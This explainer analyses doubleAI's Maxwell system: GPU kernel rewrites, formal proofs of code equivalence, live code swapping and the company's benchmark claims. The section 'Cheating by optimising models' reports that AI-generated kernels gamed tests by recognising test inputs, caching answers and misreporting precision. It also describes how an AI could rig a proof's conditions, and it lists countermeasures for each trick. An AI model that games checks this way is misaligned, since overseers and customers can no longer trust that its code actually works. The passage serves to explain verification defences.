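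The argument depends on three conditions. Every value that a thread might write must be a node further up the same chain. Parents must always have lower numbers than their children, so that no collision can produce a loop. And the hardware must write each number whole, as GPUs do for ordinary 32-bit numbers, so that colliding writes never leave a mix of two numbers. Out-of-date reads are safe for the same reason. A thread that reads an old parent still gets a node further up the chain, so it can use a copy from the fast cache beside it without checking whether the value has changed.

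Writes that join two groups are riskier to make non-atomic than writes that shorten a chain. If one thread puts node 7 under 4 while another puts it under 2, one of the two joins is lost, and the connection between 4 and 2 may be lost with it. Dropping the atomic write is harmless there only if the program keeps going over the links until nothing changes, so that a later pass makes the missing join.

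doubleAI measured the new kernel as roughly 17 times as fast as Nvidia's. Removing the atomic writes could explain all of that only if they had taken up at least 94% of the original running time, so other changes presumably helped. An ordinary compiler would not have removed them, because the source code specifies atomic writes and a compiler cannot determine that this particular algorithm works without them. An engineer could work this out, and specialists in parallel algorithms have used harmless collisions of this kind for years. But it requires reasoning about the whole algorithm, and a small mistake can produce a kernel that gives a wrong result once in a million runs.

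### doubleGraph and the live product

The replacement library, doubleGraph, is on GitHub, and cloud companies rent out all three types of GPU by the hour, so anyone who knows cuGraph could check the claims in an afternoon. Schweiger wrote in March that the gains had yet to hold up under other developers' scrutiny. Nine months later, there appears to be no outside benchmark of doubleGraph and no public reply from Nvidia. This is weak evidence either way, because few people work on GPU graph analysis and Nvidia, an investor in doubleAI, has little reason to argue about its own library in public. The most useful test would run doubleGraph and the current version of cuGraph, which Nvidia updates several times a year, on graphs that doubleAI didn't use.

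All of this work happened ahead of time. The search has since become faster, or at least doubleAI now gives it less time. In May, WarpSpeed spent a day on kernel problems that the coding company Cursor had run its own agents on for three weeks, according to *WarpSpeed Just Beat Cursor* (2026). But even a day of searching is far too long for a program that finishes in a minute.

doubleAI has not disclosed how much of this engine is in the live product. The phrase "Research behind Maxwell" on its product site could mean that Maxwell runs the same search, that it uses the kernels the search produced, or only that the same people built both. According to the November post on DeepSeek, doubleAI's staff "set" Maxwell to optimise a particular piece of software, told it which kind of delay to focus on, and gave it four GPUs. That sounds much more like the March engine with a new name than a system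 that watches a customer's program in the background.

Maxwell could plausibly use a long search in advance to build up a stock of fast designs for common computations. The live system would then recognise one of these computations in a running program and apply only the last stage, the local rewrites, to fit the stored design to the customer's chip and data. Those rewrites are small, their effect is quick to measure, and they need the kind of profile that a running program supplies.

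## How a rewrite is shown to be equivalent

A search for faster code also finds code that is fast because it is wrong, such as a kernel that saves work by skipping the last row of every table. Maxwell relies entirely on its verifier to reject such candidates, because no person reads the new machine code before it runs. doubleAI says that Maxwell formally proves every improvement, a much stronger claim than the company made for its cuGraph library in March.

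### Tests, statistics and proofs

The usual check is to run the old and new code on a set of inputs and compare the results. This takes little computing time and catches crude mistakes, but it covers only the inputs somebody chose. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

Testing a program on random inputs makes it possible to estimate how often it fails on untested ones. If a program is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs that a generator produces, it passes *m* independent tests with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. For an error rate of one in a thousand, this probability falls to 1% after about 4,600 tests. A program that passes them all therefore has, with 99% confidence, an error rate below one in a thousand. But this applies only to inputs from the same generator, and random tests can easily miss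 rare bugs. A million tests will miss a bug that needs one particular 32-bit value 99.98% of the time.

A formal proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. The verifier's developers describe the effect of each instruction as a formula, and the verifier proves from these formulas that the original and rewritten code are equivalent. The conclusion can still be wrong if a formula describes the processor incorrectly or an assumption fails in use. But people can write down and check the formulas and assumptions, whereas they can't list the untested inputs that might go wrong.

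### Proving one rewrite at a time

One way to get proven machine code is to prove that the compiler translates every program correctly. Xavier Leroy did this for CompCert, a C compiler. The proof took years, and it was possible because a compiler follows fixed rules. Nobody can prove in advance that all of a language model's suggestions will be right.

Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced in 1998, is a method in which a validator tries to prove that a particular piece of new code is equivalent to a particular piece of old code. It doesn't matter where the new code came from. If doubleAI's description is accurate, Maxwell does some form of this for every change.

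The standard tool for short pieces of code is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that takes a formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects and searches for values that make it true. The validator turns both versions into formulas and uses the solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ. If the solver finds one, anybody can confirm the difference by running both versions. If it proves that no such input exists, the versions are equivalent. It may also run out of time and give no answer.

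Suppose a program divides a whole number *x* by two and drops any fraction. A shift, which moves every binary digit one place to the right, is among the cheapest instructions and nearly does the job. It turns 7 (binary 111) into 3 (binary 11), as division does. But C and many other languages round −3/2 towards zero, to −1, and the shift gives −2. Compilers therefore add a couple of instructions to correct negative numbers. To find out whether the plain shift would do, the validator gives the solver the formula

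*x* / 2 ≠ *x* >> 1

where >> means the shift, and the solver returns a counterexample such as −3. If the profile contains no negative numbers, the validator can add a condition:

*x* ≥ 0 and *x* / 2 ≠ *x* >> 1

Now there is no solution. Many solvers prove this by treating each of the 32 binary digits as a true-or-false variable and both calculations as logic circuits. When a partial choice of digits leads to a contradiction, the solver records the cause and rules out every other choice that shares it, so it doesn't have to try the two billion non-negative values one by one.

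The shift is now proven equivalent to the division, but only for *x* ≥ 0, so the faster code needs a guard that sends negative numbers to the original code. Maxwell uses such guards, according to Constantin. The validator must then prove that the guard, the fast code and the fallback together behave like the original. For a single division, the guard would take about as long to run as the correction it replaces, so a guard is useful only when one check covers a lot of work.

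### Which differences matter

Two whole-number results either match or differ. Most scientific and AI programs use floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of digits, so the order of the arithmetic can affect the result.

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the processor rounds results in that range to a multiple of 8. If a program adds 100,000,000, 3, 3 and 3 from left to right, each sum rounds back down to 100,000,000. A GPU would normally divide the work among threads and add in pairs. The first pair gives 100,000,000, the second gives 6, and their sum rounds to 100,000,008. The exact answer is 100,000,009, so the GPU version is more accurate as well as faster.

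A validator that requires identical bits would reject the faster version, along with most good GPU code. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, observe that optimised kernels almost never match the original bit for bit, because most optimisations reorder the arithmetic. They instead treat the numbers as exact, so the order of operations doesn't matter.

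Kernels can meet that definition too and still give different results, as their main example shows. Softmax, a step in every large language model, turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. A simple kernel computes e to the power of each score and divides by the total. A better one, used in the FlashAttention method, subtracts the largest score from every score first. In exact arithmetic the subtraction cancels out, so the kernels are equivalent. But e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit number. Given two scores of 100, the simple kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number" (NaN), while the better one returns one half for each.

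A third definition accepts any result within some tolerance of the original program's result. It suits approximate calculations, but the errors can add up. If a system replaced its code a hundred times, and each version's results could differ by 0.1% from those of the version before, the last version's results could differ from the first's by about 10%. Globes reports that Maxwell's instructions evolve over time, so under this definition Maxwell would need to compare every version with the original program.

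Parallel programs raise a different problem, because many have several correct outputs for the same input. Suppose a route-finding program can reach node D in two steps through either B or C, and records the route whose thread arrives first. It may then answer B on one run and C on the next. A sensible requirement is that the new program produce only outputs that the original could have produced. A program that always answers B can then replace one that answers B or C, but not the other way round.

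A definition of equivalence also has to cover how arrays are laid out in memory. The loop from the discussion of profiles adds arrays `a` and `b` into `c`. Suppose `c` starts one place after `a` in the same block of memory. If `a` begins 1, 0, 0, 0 and `b` is all ones, the original loop writes 2, 3, 4, 5, because each result becomes an input to the next addition. A version that adds all the pairs at once writes 2, 1, 1, 1. The two versions are equivalent only if the arrays don't overlap.

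The definition of equivalence also has to cover programs that never finish. If it required only that the answers agree when both programs finish, a program that loops forever would count as equivalent to every program. The new code must therefore finish whenever the old code does. A web server is supposed to run indefinitely, so a validator has to compare its responses one by one, or prove separately that each function inside it is equivalent to the original. The definition can't include running time, or no speed-up would qualify, even though differences in timing can leak secrets.

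### Why a verifier rejects some correct code

No method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, because such a method could also be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. To see the connection, take any program P and write a second program that runs P, ignores its output and then prints 1. The second program is equivalent to one that prints 1 immediately if and only if P finishes. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a verifier could check every state, but a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² of them.

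A practical verifier therefore needs a third answer besides "equivalent" and "different". Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a verifier for CEL, a small language for writing rules such as access policies. If a possible fault depends on a function that the verifier can't analyse, it reports the case as "Inconclusive". An optimiser can treat that answer as a rejection and keep the original code, which still works. This may mean losing a speedup from a correct rewrite, but that is less serious than accepting a wrong one, which can corrupt a customer's data.

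*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) describes an experiment in which a verifier rejected two versions of a kernel, the first incorrect and the second correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to write a kernel ending in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its first version replaced any number less than zero and passed the rest through unchanged. Floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which isn't less than zero, so the kernel returned −0.0 where the original returned +0.0, and the verifier rejected it. Claude then changed the test to "less than or equal to zero", which was correct for every input, but the verifier rejected that version too because its solver couldn't connect the new form with the original's definition. The verifier accepted a third version.

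Even a difference in the sign of a zero could become serious in a later step, because 1 divided by −0.0 gives minus infinity and 1 divided by +0.0 gives plus infinity. A verifier that checks one kernel at a time can't determine whether there is such a step.

### Published proofs about GPU kernels and machine code

Driscoll and colleagues present their system, Volta, as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It runs each kernel with symbols in place of numbers, so the output is a formula such as e^*x*₁ / (e^*x*₁ + e^*x*₂). It runs one thread at a time up to the next barrier, a point where threads wait for one another, and records which memory each thread reads or writes. If two threads use the same location between barriers and at least one writes to it, Volta reports a data race, an error whose effects depend on timing. The researchers proved that without a race or a deadlock (threads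 waiting for one another forever), every order of running the threads gives the same formula, so Volta needs to run only one order. Volta then compares the two kernels' formulas. This took under three minutes on every benchmark.

Volta requires table sizes, branches and memory addresses to be known in advance. Neural networks usually meet this condition, but graph programs generally don't, because they follow links in the data, so each address depends on what was stored at the previous one.

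*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, November 2026) takes a different approach and has AI agents write the proofs. They write them in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small core program checks every step, so an agent's mistake makes the proof fail and never produces a false theorem. The paper's definition of equivalence is unusually complete. For every permitted input, and every state of memory that holds that input in the agreed place, the kernel must finish without a fault and leave the correct result in the agreed place. The input and output areas must not overlap. The proofs treat arithmetic as exact, so separate tests have to deal with rounding.

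One of their examples is a matrix-multiplication kernel of about 300 lines that is missing one barrier. Without the barrier, a thread can overwrite data that another thread is still reading. The kernel can still pass every test, because the reads may always finish first on a given GPU, but Nvidia doesn't guarantee that order. LARK finds the race and where the barrier belongs.

LARK also proved nine of ten kernels from widely used AI software. The researchers first had to adapt the kernels, in most cases changing their meaning slightly, such as by reading a 64-bit index as 32 bits, and each theorem is about the adapted version. LARK rejected the tenth because one thread read a value while another was writing it, though this race was harmless because the kernel then discarded the value. The agents read between 62 million and 529 million tokens for each proven kernel.

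Browne and colleagues worked with 32-bit floating-point numbers instead of exact ones. Their definition of the right function includes the order of addition, so a kernel that adds in pairs, like the one above, would fail. This gives strong assurance but rules out reordering additions, which is one of the main ways to make GPU code faster. Claude Opus 5 produced kernels that computed the right function for all 30 of their problems, but only 22 also passed a separate check for memory errors and data races. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 18 kernels computed the right function and 11 also passed the second check.

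None of these systems could have certified the best-known part of doubleAI's cuGraph work, the kernel for weakly connected components. This kernel deliberately lets threads overwrite each other's updates. LARK rejects any race, even a harmless one, as well as atomic operations, which Nvidia's original uses. A proof would need an argument specific to the kernel's algorithm. A language model might well find one, but the verifier would have to be able to check it.

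These systems also don't check the machine code. Volta reads PTX, which Driscoll and colleagues call the lowest documented level of Nvidia's software. Nvidia's tools then translate PTX into machine code, the instructions that the chip executes. A verifier for machine code would need an exact description of those instructions, which Nvidia doesn't fully document. Nvidia is an investor in doubleAI and may have given it such a description, or Maxwell may produce PTX and rely on Nvidia's tools to translate it correctly.

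For CPUs, proofs about machine code became much more practical in the autumn of 2026. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof covering everything one Linux program does, down to its x86 instructions. Proofs about the binary don't require trusting the compiler. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, reported over three million lines of Lean proof for the core protections of the messaging app Signal.

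This makes doubleAI's claim more believable than it would have been two years ago. But those teams chose their programs and worked on them in advance, while Maxwell would have to prove equivalence for whatever program a customer runs. Its task is easier in one respect, since the old machine code already defines the correct behaviour and nobody has to write a separate specification. A faithful rewrite will therefore also preserve the original's bugs.

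### How doubleAI checked its cuGraph kernels

In its March 2026 technical post, doubleAI described a different check. For each algorithm, it paired a generator of difficult graphs with an algorithmic verifier, a program that tests whether an output is correct for a given graph.

Checking an answer is often easier than computing it. Suppose a kernel computes each node's distance in steps from a starting node, in a connected graph whose links work in both directions. The verifier checks that the starting node has distance 0, that linked nodes have distances that differ by at most 1, and that every other node has a neighbour one step closer to the start. Only the correct distances pass all three checks, so the verifier can confirm the answer without Nvidia's version.

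PageRank is harder to check because its answers are approximate. It scores each node by the scores of the nodes that link to it and repeats the calculation until the scores settle, so two correct programs can stop at slightly different scores. An arbitrary tolerance for these differences could let a wrong program pass. In a graph with a million nodes, the average score is one millionth, so a tolerance of one ten-thousandth per node would accept a program that returned zero for almost every node.

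doubleAI derived its tolerance from the theory of how PageRank converges. The standard argument is that each repetition shrinks the total distance between any two sets of scores to at most α times what it was, where α is a setting usually equal to 0.85. If the last repetition changed the scores by a total of *r*, the remaining distance to the exact answer is at most

α*r* / (1 − α)

With *r* = 0.000001, that is about 0.0000057. Two correct programs that stop at this point can therefore differ by a total of at most 0.0000113, plus a small rounding error. A verifier with this tolerance will accept both and reject a program that returns zeros.

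Community detection, which divides a graph into closely linked groups, often has no single correct answer. doubleAI therefore used planted communities, where the generator chooses the groups first and builds a graph around them. For example, it might put 1,000 nodes into ten equal groups, linking nodes in the same group with a probability of 30% and nodes in different groups with a probability of 1%. Each node then has about 30 links inside its group and 9 outside. A good program should recover the groups almost exactly, whatever names it gives them. This is a reasonable test, but real networks rarely have such clear groups, and a kernel that finds them may still do badly on faint ones.

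The approach closely resembles a theory that doubleAI's founders had published earlier. Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, address the same problem as Diligent Learning, that errors accumulate over a long series of steps, and their remedy is also to check each step. An AI model proposes several candidates for the step, each with an "example validator" that judges its output on a given input, and the system keeps only the candidates that pass on *m* random inputs. If there are *N* candidates and

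*m* ≥ ln(*N*/δ) / ε

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving candidate has an error rate of at most ε. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ is the "probably" and ε the "approximately".

With 100 candidates, the formula requires about 9,200 test inputs for 99% confidence that the error rate is at most one in a thousand. For a limit of one in a billion it requires 9.2 billion, and no number of tests brings the limit to zero. The guarantee also holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said this isn't logical proof, which they considered relevant only in narrow domains such as theorem proving and games.

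### Cheating by optimising models

An AI system scored by tests may find ways to pass them without doing the work. In March, doubleAI reported that candidates had recognised test inputs, stored state between calls and misreported parameters. For instance, a kernel might identify a test graph by its number of nodes and links and return a stored answer. It might compute the result on an untimed first call and reuse it on the timed ones. Or it might stop PageRank early and report that it had met the requested precision. A search that rewards high scores will keep whatever produces them, so these tricks can arise without any intention to deceive.

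Better testing can counter each trick, and a well-designed formal proof rules them out altogether.

| Trick | Countermeasure in testing | Why a proof would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising test inputs | Draw new inputs for every check | The kernel must be right for all inputs |
| Storing answers between calls | Change the data between calls, or restart the program | The kernel must work from every initial state of memory |
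| Misreporting parameters | Set the parameters outside the kernel and recompute what it reports | The task fixes the parameters before the kernel exists |

LARK has all three of these protections. But an AI that can't cheat on a proof might still cheat on the statement to be proved, if it could choose the conditions. For example, it might require *x* to be both positive and negative. No input meets that condition, so any code would satisfy the theorem. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by generating the statement from fixed definitions and proving that its conditions can hold. With a live optimiser, the trick would do little damage, because the condition would always fail and the guard would return to the original code. It would be more dangerous if the proof relied on a condition that the guard didn't check.

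### The claim of formal proof

Between March and October, doubleAI's public description of how it checks rewrites changed from generated tests to formal proof of every improvement. This is a large change, but the word "verified" can obscure it. The product site still says that the system "verified" its version of cuGraph, which meant only that this version passed the tests above.

According to Globes, Maxwell's verifier is based on algorithms, is separate from standard language models, and approves only code "mathematically proven to be correct". This separation is good practice, because a language model can write a convincing argument for a wrong kernel. But the March verifier was also an algorithm that checked a model's output, so the separation doesn't show that the new one works by proof. Globes also reports that doubleAI uses the same verifier for formal proofs in mathematics and computer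 science. This is a better hint, because it would fit a proof checker like Lean's, with AI models supplying the proofs.

There appears to be no published proof from Maxwell, no specification of its verifier and no paper describing it. doubleAI's site doesn't define equivalence either. Zellic, the security company behind Leip's announcement, put its work online, and every LARK result comes with files that anyone can check in Lean without running LARK. With a similar file for even one of Maxwell's rewrites, readers could check the proof of equivalence themselves.

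The most important missing detail is how Maxwell treats floating-point numbers. If the new code must match the old bit for bit, the verifier has to reject most reordered sums, and large gains on GPUs become harder to explain. Proofs that assume exact arithmetic or allow a tolerance would make the gains easier to explain, but "equivalent" would then permit small numerical differences, or large ones in cases like softmax. The recorded demonstrations don't show which approach Maxwell takes. Both versions of the Whisper script produce identical transcripts, but small changes in the underlying numbers seldom change a word. The graph demonstration prints identical results, which is slightly stronger evidence of an exact match, though a program may round numbers before printing them.

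doubleAI also hasn't disclosed how long a proof takes or how often the verifier rejects a candidate. LARK's proofs were far too slow to produce during a one-minute script, and even Volta's limit of three minutes would be too long. A solver can handle a small change like the shift in a fraction of a second, but not a new algorithm. If Maxwell draws on a stock of designs prepared in advance, doubleAI could prove each design beforehand, under stated conditions such as "the arrays don't overlap" or "the length is a multiple of sixteen". The live system would then only have to establish that the running program matches the design, and check the conditions each time it uses the faster code.

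## Swapping code in a running program and falling back

Once Maxwell has a faster version of a function and an accompanying proof, it still has to swap that version into a program that is running the old one. According to Globes, it changes live code "at both the hardware and middleware layers", where middleware means the libraries and other software between a program and the machine. doubleAI appears to have published nothing more specific about the mechanism. But operating systems and language engines have swapped code in running programs for decades, using much the same steps.

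### Replacing a function

An optimiser first writes the new machine code into an unused part of the program's memory and marks that part as executable. The program does not run this code yet, because no instruction jumps to it.

It then needs a safe point, a place where it can work out everything the new version needs from what the old version has in registers and memory. The start of a function is the easiest choice. The calling convention fixes which registers hold the arguments, and the function hasn't done any work yet, so either version can run from there.

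To redirect calls on an Intel or AMD processor, the optimiser can overwrite the first five bytes of the old function with a jump to the new one. A thread that arrives during the change might read part of the old code and part of the jump, and crash. When Linux patches itself, it avoids this by first replacing the first byte with a breakpoint, which diverts any arriving thread to a handler. It then writes the other four bytes, and finally replaces the breakpoint with the first byte of the jump. The five bytes may have held two or three short instructions, so in an ordinary program the optimiser must also check that no thread has paused partway through them.

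Changing an address is easier to do safely than changing an instruction. Programs usually call library functions through a table of addresses, and a processor can overwrite one entry in a single step. This doesn't redirect calls that bypass the table, and redirecting a function at its entrance doesn't affect copies that a compiler has merged into other functions.

Swapping code is easier in Python, because a Python program looks up most functions by name as it runs. An optimiser can attach a new function to the name, although a script that has already run `from networkx import betweenness_centrality` keeps its own reference to the old one. NetworkX, the network-analysis library in doubleAI's CPU demonstration, officially supports replacing functions. RAPIDS's *GPU Accelerated NetworkX Backend* explains that the library can send calls to separately installed replacements without changes to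 the user's code. A tool that used this feature would not have to modify the binary, which doubleAI says Maxwell does.

Threads already inside the old function can finish there while new calls go to the new version. The optimiser must keep the old code in memory as long as any thread might return to it. Both versions run side by side for a while, which is harmless if they store data in the same form. If the new version stores a shared table by column and the old one by row, the optimiser has to stop every thread at a safe point, convert the table and switch all the threads together.

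Some functions, such as the main loop of a server, run for months without returning, so redirecting new calls doesn't affect the call already running. The optimiser has to move a thread from the middle of the old loop to the middle of the new one, which engineers call on-stack replacement. Suppose the old loop has added up 400,000 of a million whole numbers, and the new loop adds sixteen at a time into sixteen partial totals. The optimiser can put the old total into one partial total, set the other fifteen to zero, and start the new loop at the next number.

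### Replacing a GPU kernel

Kernels are much easier to replace, because a GPU normally runs each one to the end and the CPU launches the next. The optimiser loads the new kernel onto the GPU in advance and changes which kernel the next launch starts. Launches already in the queue still use the old kernel. The new kernel may need a different number of threads, so the optimiser has to control the whole launch, not just the kernel's address.

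If one new kernel does the work of two old ones, the swap has to happen before the first old kernel starts, because otherwise the merged kernel would repeat the first one's work. Many programs also record a long sequence of launches and replay it to save CPU time, so the optimiser has to edit the recording. A few kernels stay on the GPU for as long as the program runs, which leaves no gap between launches in which to swap them.

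The GPU demonstration on doubleAI's site had many gaps between launches. Whisper produces a transcript one token at a time, and each token probably takes a hundred or more launches.

### Guards and the way back

A guard for a GPU kernel often checks the size of the data. Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025), in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, had a language model write kernels for fixed sizes, because many optimisations suit only one size. Their largest gain was in layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a neural network. The new kernel ran 4.8 times as fast as PyTorch's own on an Nvidia L40S, for an array of 16 × 64 × 256 × 256 numbers. On a smaller array, a kernel like this could read or write past the end. Before launching it, the CPU can compare the array's four dimensions with the expected ones in a few nanoseconds. If any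 differs, the CPU can start the original kernel without restoring anything, because the fast one hasn't run.

A condition that fails while the fast code is running is harder to deal with. The engines that run Java and JavaScript handle it by deoptimisation, which Urs Hölzle, Craig Chambers and David Ungar described in 1992 for the language Self. The engine stops the fast code, reconstructs the state that the slower code would have had at that point, and continues in the slower code.

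Suppose a loop calls a small function to get the price of each order and adds the price to a total. The fast version adds sixteen prices at once, but only if they are all whole numbers. Order 700, counting from zero, costs 19.99. The guard checks each group before the fast version adds it, so the check fails on the group that starts at order 688.

| What the original loop needs | What the fast code has | How to restore it |
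|---|---|---|
| The position in the list | The memory address 12,752, in a list that starts at 10,000 with four bytes per price | (12,752 − 10,000) / 4 = 688 |
| One running total | Sixteen partial totals | Add them up |
| An object describing the current order | The order's details in registers, with no object | Create the object and fill it in |
| A record of the call to the price function, if the loop stopped inside it | No record, because the compiler merged that function into the loop | Build the record, including the place to return to |
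| The instruction to resume at | The number of the guard that failed | Look it up in a table |

The engine's compiler can write this table for every guard because it tracks how both versions relate to the same source code. Maxwell starts from a binary that another compiler produced, where a variable may move between registers or disappear. It would have to work out how the two versions correspond, and its proof would have to cover the return to the original code as well as the fast code.

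Restoring variables isn't enough if the fast code has overwritten its input or sent a message over the network, since running the original might repeat the effect. The optimiser can put every guard before such effects, or it can write results to spare memory and release them only when all the conditions have held. For example, a GPU kernel might set a flag when it meets an unexpected value, and the CPU would then discard the output and run the original kernel on the untouched input. Using spare memory this way is simple and safe, but it takes extra memory and wastes the work done in the failed attempt. Maxwell may well use a similar method on whole functions, because it avoids most of the table above.

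The widely available tool cudf.pandas already falls back in a similar way between processors. It runs unchanged pandas scripts on a GPU and moves unsupported operations to the CPU, according to Nvidia's *speed up pandas data pipelines without rewriting code*. A talk at PyData Global (2023) covered the techniques it uses, which are customised imports and proxy objects that stand in for the real tables. Since the script holds only the proxy, the table can be in either processor's memory. But an operation that falls back may first have to wait for the data to be copied. At 25 gigabytes a second, copying a 5-gigabyte table takes a fifth of a second.

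### When specialisation stops paying

If the condition holds with probability *p*, a call to specialised code takes on average

guard + *p* × fast + (1 − *p*) × (slow + switching)

where "fast" and "slow" are the running times of the two versions and "switching" is everything a failure adds, including wasted work. Specialisation pays as long as this is less than "slow", the time without it. Rearranging gives

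*p* > (guard + switching) / (slow + switching − fast)

For example, the original code might take 100 microseconds, the fast version 25, and the guard 1. If switching takes 20 microseconds, the condition has to hold 21/95, or 22%, of the time to break even. If switching takes 1,000 microseconds, that rises to 1,001/1,075, or 93%.

| How often the condition holds | Speed-up with a 20 µs switch | Speed-up with a 1,000 µs switch |
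|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.7× | 2.7× |
| 90% | 2.8× | 0.75× |
| 50% | 1.4× | 0.18× |

If falling back takes little time, an optimiser can still speed up a program by relying on conditions that often fail. When falling back is slow, relying on a condition that holds nine times in ten makes the program a third slower. The averages also don't show how slow individual calls can be. In the top right-hand case, the program runs 2.7 times as fast overall, but one call in a hundred takes eleven times as long as before, which could be unacceptable in a payment system with a strict time limit.

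*p* can also change. A condition that holds for 99% of daytime requests may fail on most of the records in a nightly batch job, so the optimiser has to keep counting failures after the swap and withdraw code that no longer saves time. Java engines do this by recompiling a function without an assumption that has failed too often. A proof of equivalence doesn't prevent this slowdown, because code that keeps falling back is still correct.

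### The two recorded demonstrations

By doubleAI's figures, 180 transcriptions with Whisper-small on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, took 106.23 seconds without Maxwell and 49.82 with it. The CPU demonstration computes betweenness centrality, a measure of how many of the shortest routes through a network pass through each node. *Accelerating GPU betweenness centrality* lists uses such as planning for power-grid failures and studying the human brain, and notes that the measure takes a lot of computation. Fifteen runs took 61.44 seconds without Maxwell and 17.50 with it. The overall speed-ups of 2.1× and 3.5× combine the time before the swap with the time after it.

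The totals limit how late the swap could have happened. If the fifteen runs take equal time, at most four can have finished on the old code, because five would need 20.48 seconds. Each possible number of old-code runs implies a different speed for the new code. The last column extends the same script to 150 runs.

| Runs at the old speed | Time left for the other runs | Speed-up of the new code | Overall speed-up with 150 runs |
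|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.50 s | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| 1 | 13.40 s | 4.3× | 4.2× |
| 2 | 9.31 s | 5.7× | 5.4× |
| 3 | 5.21 s | 9.4× | 8.1× |
| 4 | 1.12 s | 40× | 20× |

These figures assume that Maxwell swapped the code between runs and that watching the program took no time. Any fixed start-up time, such as loading the library, would lower the limit, while runs of unequal length could raise it. Programs that compute betweenness often save time by searching from only a sample of *k* nodes, and Nvidia shows that the time grows considerably with *k*. If the script had increased *k* steadily, so that the last run took fifteen times as long as the first, seven runs could have finished at the old speed. doubleAI doesn't mention any such variation in its description.

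Even a 40× speed-up is plausible for this program because NetworkX, as RAPIDS points out, is written in pure Python, and compiled code often runs loops tens of times faster than Python does. So we can't tell from the recording whether Maxwell had moderately better code from the start or much better code after sixteen seconds. Running the script 150 times would distinguish the two, since the overall speed-up would stay at 3.5× in the first case and rise to about 20× in the second.

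By the same calculation, Whisper ran at most 84 transcriptions on the old code. If the new code made the whole job 4.25 times as fast, doubleAI's headline figure for inference kernels, the swap came after about 55 transcriptions, or 32 seconds. If the new code was 2.1 times as fast, it was running from the start.

### Found during the run or retrieved

Four runs of the network analysis at the old speed take about sixteen seconds. A language model that writes 200 tokens a second would produce about 3,300 in that time, enough to draft one function of perhaps 300 lines. Parallel agents could write many drafts, but they could hardly fit in the several rounds of compiling, timing and revising that WarpSpeed's agents went through.

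Both jobs are also familiar. Whisper is among the most widely used speech models. Betweenness centrality is one of the algorithms in cuGraph, as Nvidia notes, and doubleAI had rewritten every kernel in that library by March. Those kernels can't run on a CPU, so Maxwell can't have reused them directly, but the way they divide up the work might carry over. doubleAI says the Whisper script ran "from a cold start" both with and without Maxwell, so the phrase presumably describes the script and doesn't rule out that Maxwell had stored code.

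Retrieval therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of the gain, at least on the GPU. The CPU script may have sped up because a conventional compiler translated its Python loop into machine code within a few seconds, with no AI search or stored design. A demonstration on a newly written algorithm, with the time of each repetition shown on screen, would be much better evidence that Maxwell finds code while a program runs.

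Whether Maxwell retrieves stored code or searches for new code matters mainly to companies that wrote their heaviest computation themselves, because there is no stored version to retrieve and the search may take a day. Customers who use popular libraries can get stored code, which is as fast as new code and arrives sooner.

### Short scripts and long-running services

Observing, searching, proving and swapping all take processor time, so the new code has to save more time than they use. Suppose they take 60 seconds, and the new code saves 73 microseconds a call, as in the best case of the break-even example. The program then needs about 820,000 calls to break even. A service with 1,000 calls a second reaches that point in about 14 minutes and saves time on every call after that. A script that makes 10,000 calls and exits can save at most 0.73 seconds, even if the faster code is ready at the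 first call.

Storing results changes this for scripts that run often. A one-minute job that starts every hour runs for 12 hours a month. If Maxwell keeps the code from earlier runs, only the first run has to wait for it. Maxwell would still need to recognise that the program, its libraries and the machine are the same as before, and check again if any of them has changed.

A long-running service makes more calls that can benefit from optimised code, but its conditions change through the day. doubleAI measured its DeepSeek service with one to 1,024 simultaneous sessions, and code that suits a handful of sessions may do badly with hundreds. A sensible optimiser would keep several versions and choose between them by load. It would also need a gap between the thresholds for switching, such as moving to the busy version at 70 sessions and back at 50. With a single threshold of 60, a load hovering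 around that number could make it switch every few seconds.

Many of the services that would gain most from faster code have little need to swap it in while they run. Large websites run on many servers, and their operators routinely install new versions by restarting the servers one at a time while the others handle the traffic. They could install Maxwell's code this way, after testing it. Live swapping is more useful for programs that lose hours of work or a large store of data in memory when they stop, such as a long simulation or a busy database.

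## Speed-ups on data pipelines and single GPU kernels

In the recorded demonstrations, Maxwell made one script 2.1 times as fast and another 3.5 times as fast. On its product site, doubleAI advertises larger gains on other work, 38× for data pipelines and 4.25× for AI inference kernels, but doesn't give the workload, processor or baseline for either figure. In its November post on DeepSeek, doubleAI links the words "data pipelines" to a July post about pandas, and "kernels" to the May results on Blackwell GPUs. The two advertised figures probably come from that work or from later work based on it.

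### The 38× figure

A typical data pipeline reads a file, discards bad records, joins the rest to another table and adds up totals by group. Many analysts write these steps in pandas. doubleAI published its post, "Blazing Fast pandas Without Changing a Line", on 26 July 2026, three months before it launched Maxwell. The kernels doubleAI rewrote are the compiled routines inside the library, such as those for sorting and joining. A script calls these routines by name, so new ones can speed it up without an edit. The new routines have to exist before the script starts, which suggests that the 38× speed-up came from code prepared ahead of time. Constantin reports that the company described the tests as "real-world workloads".

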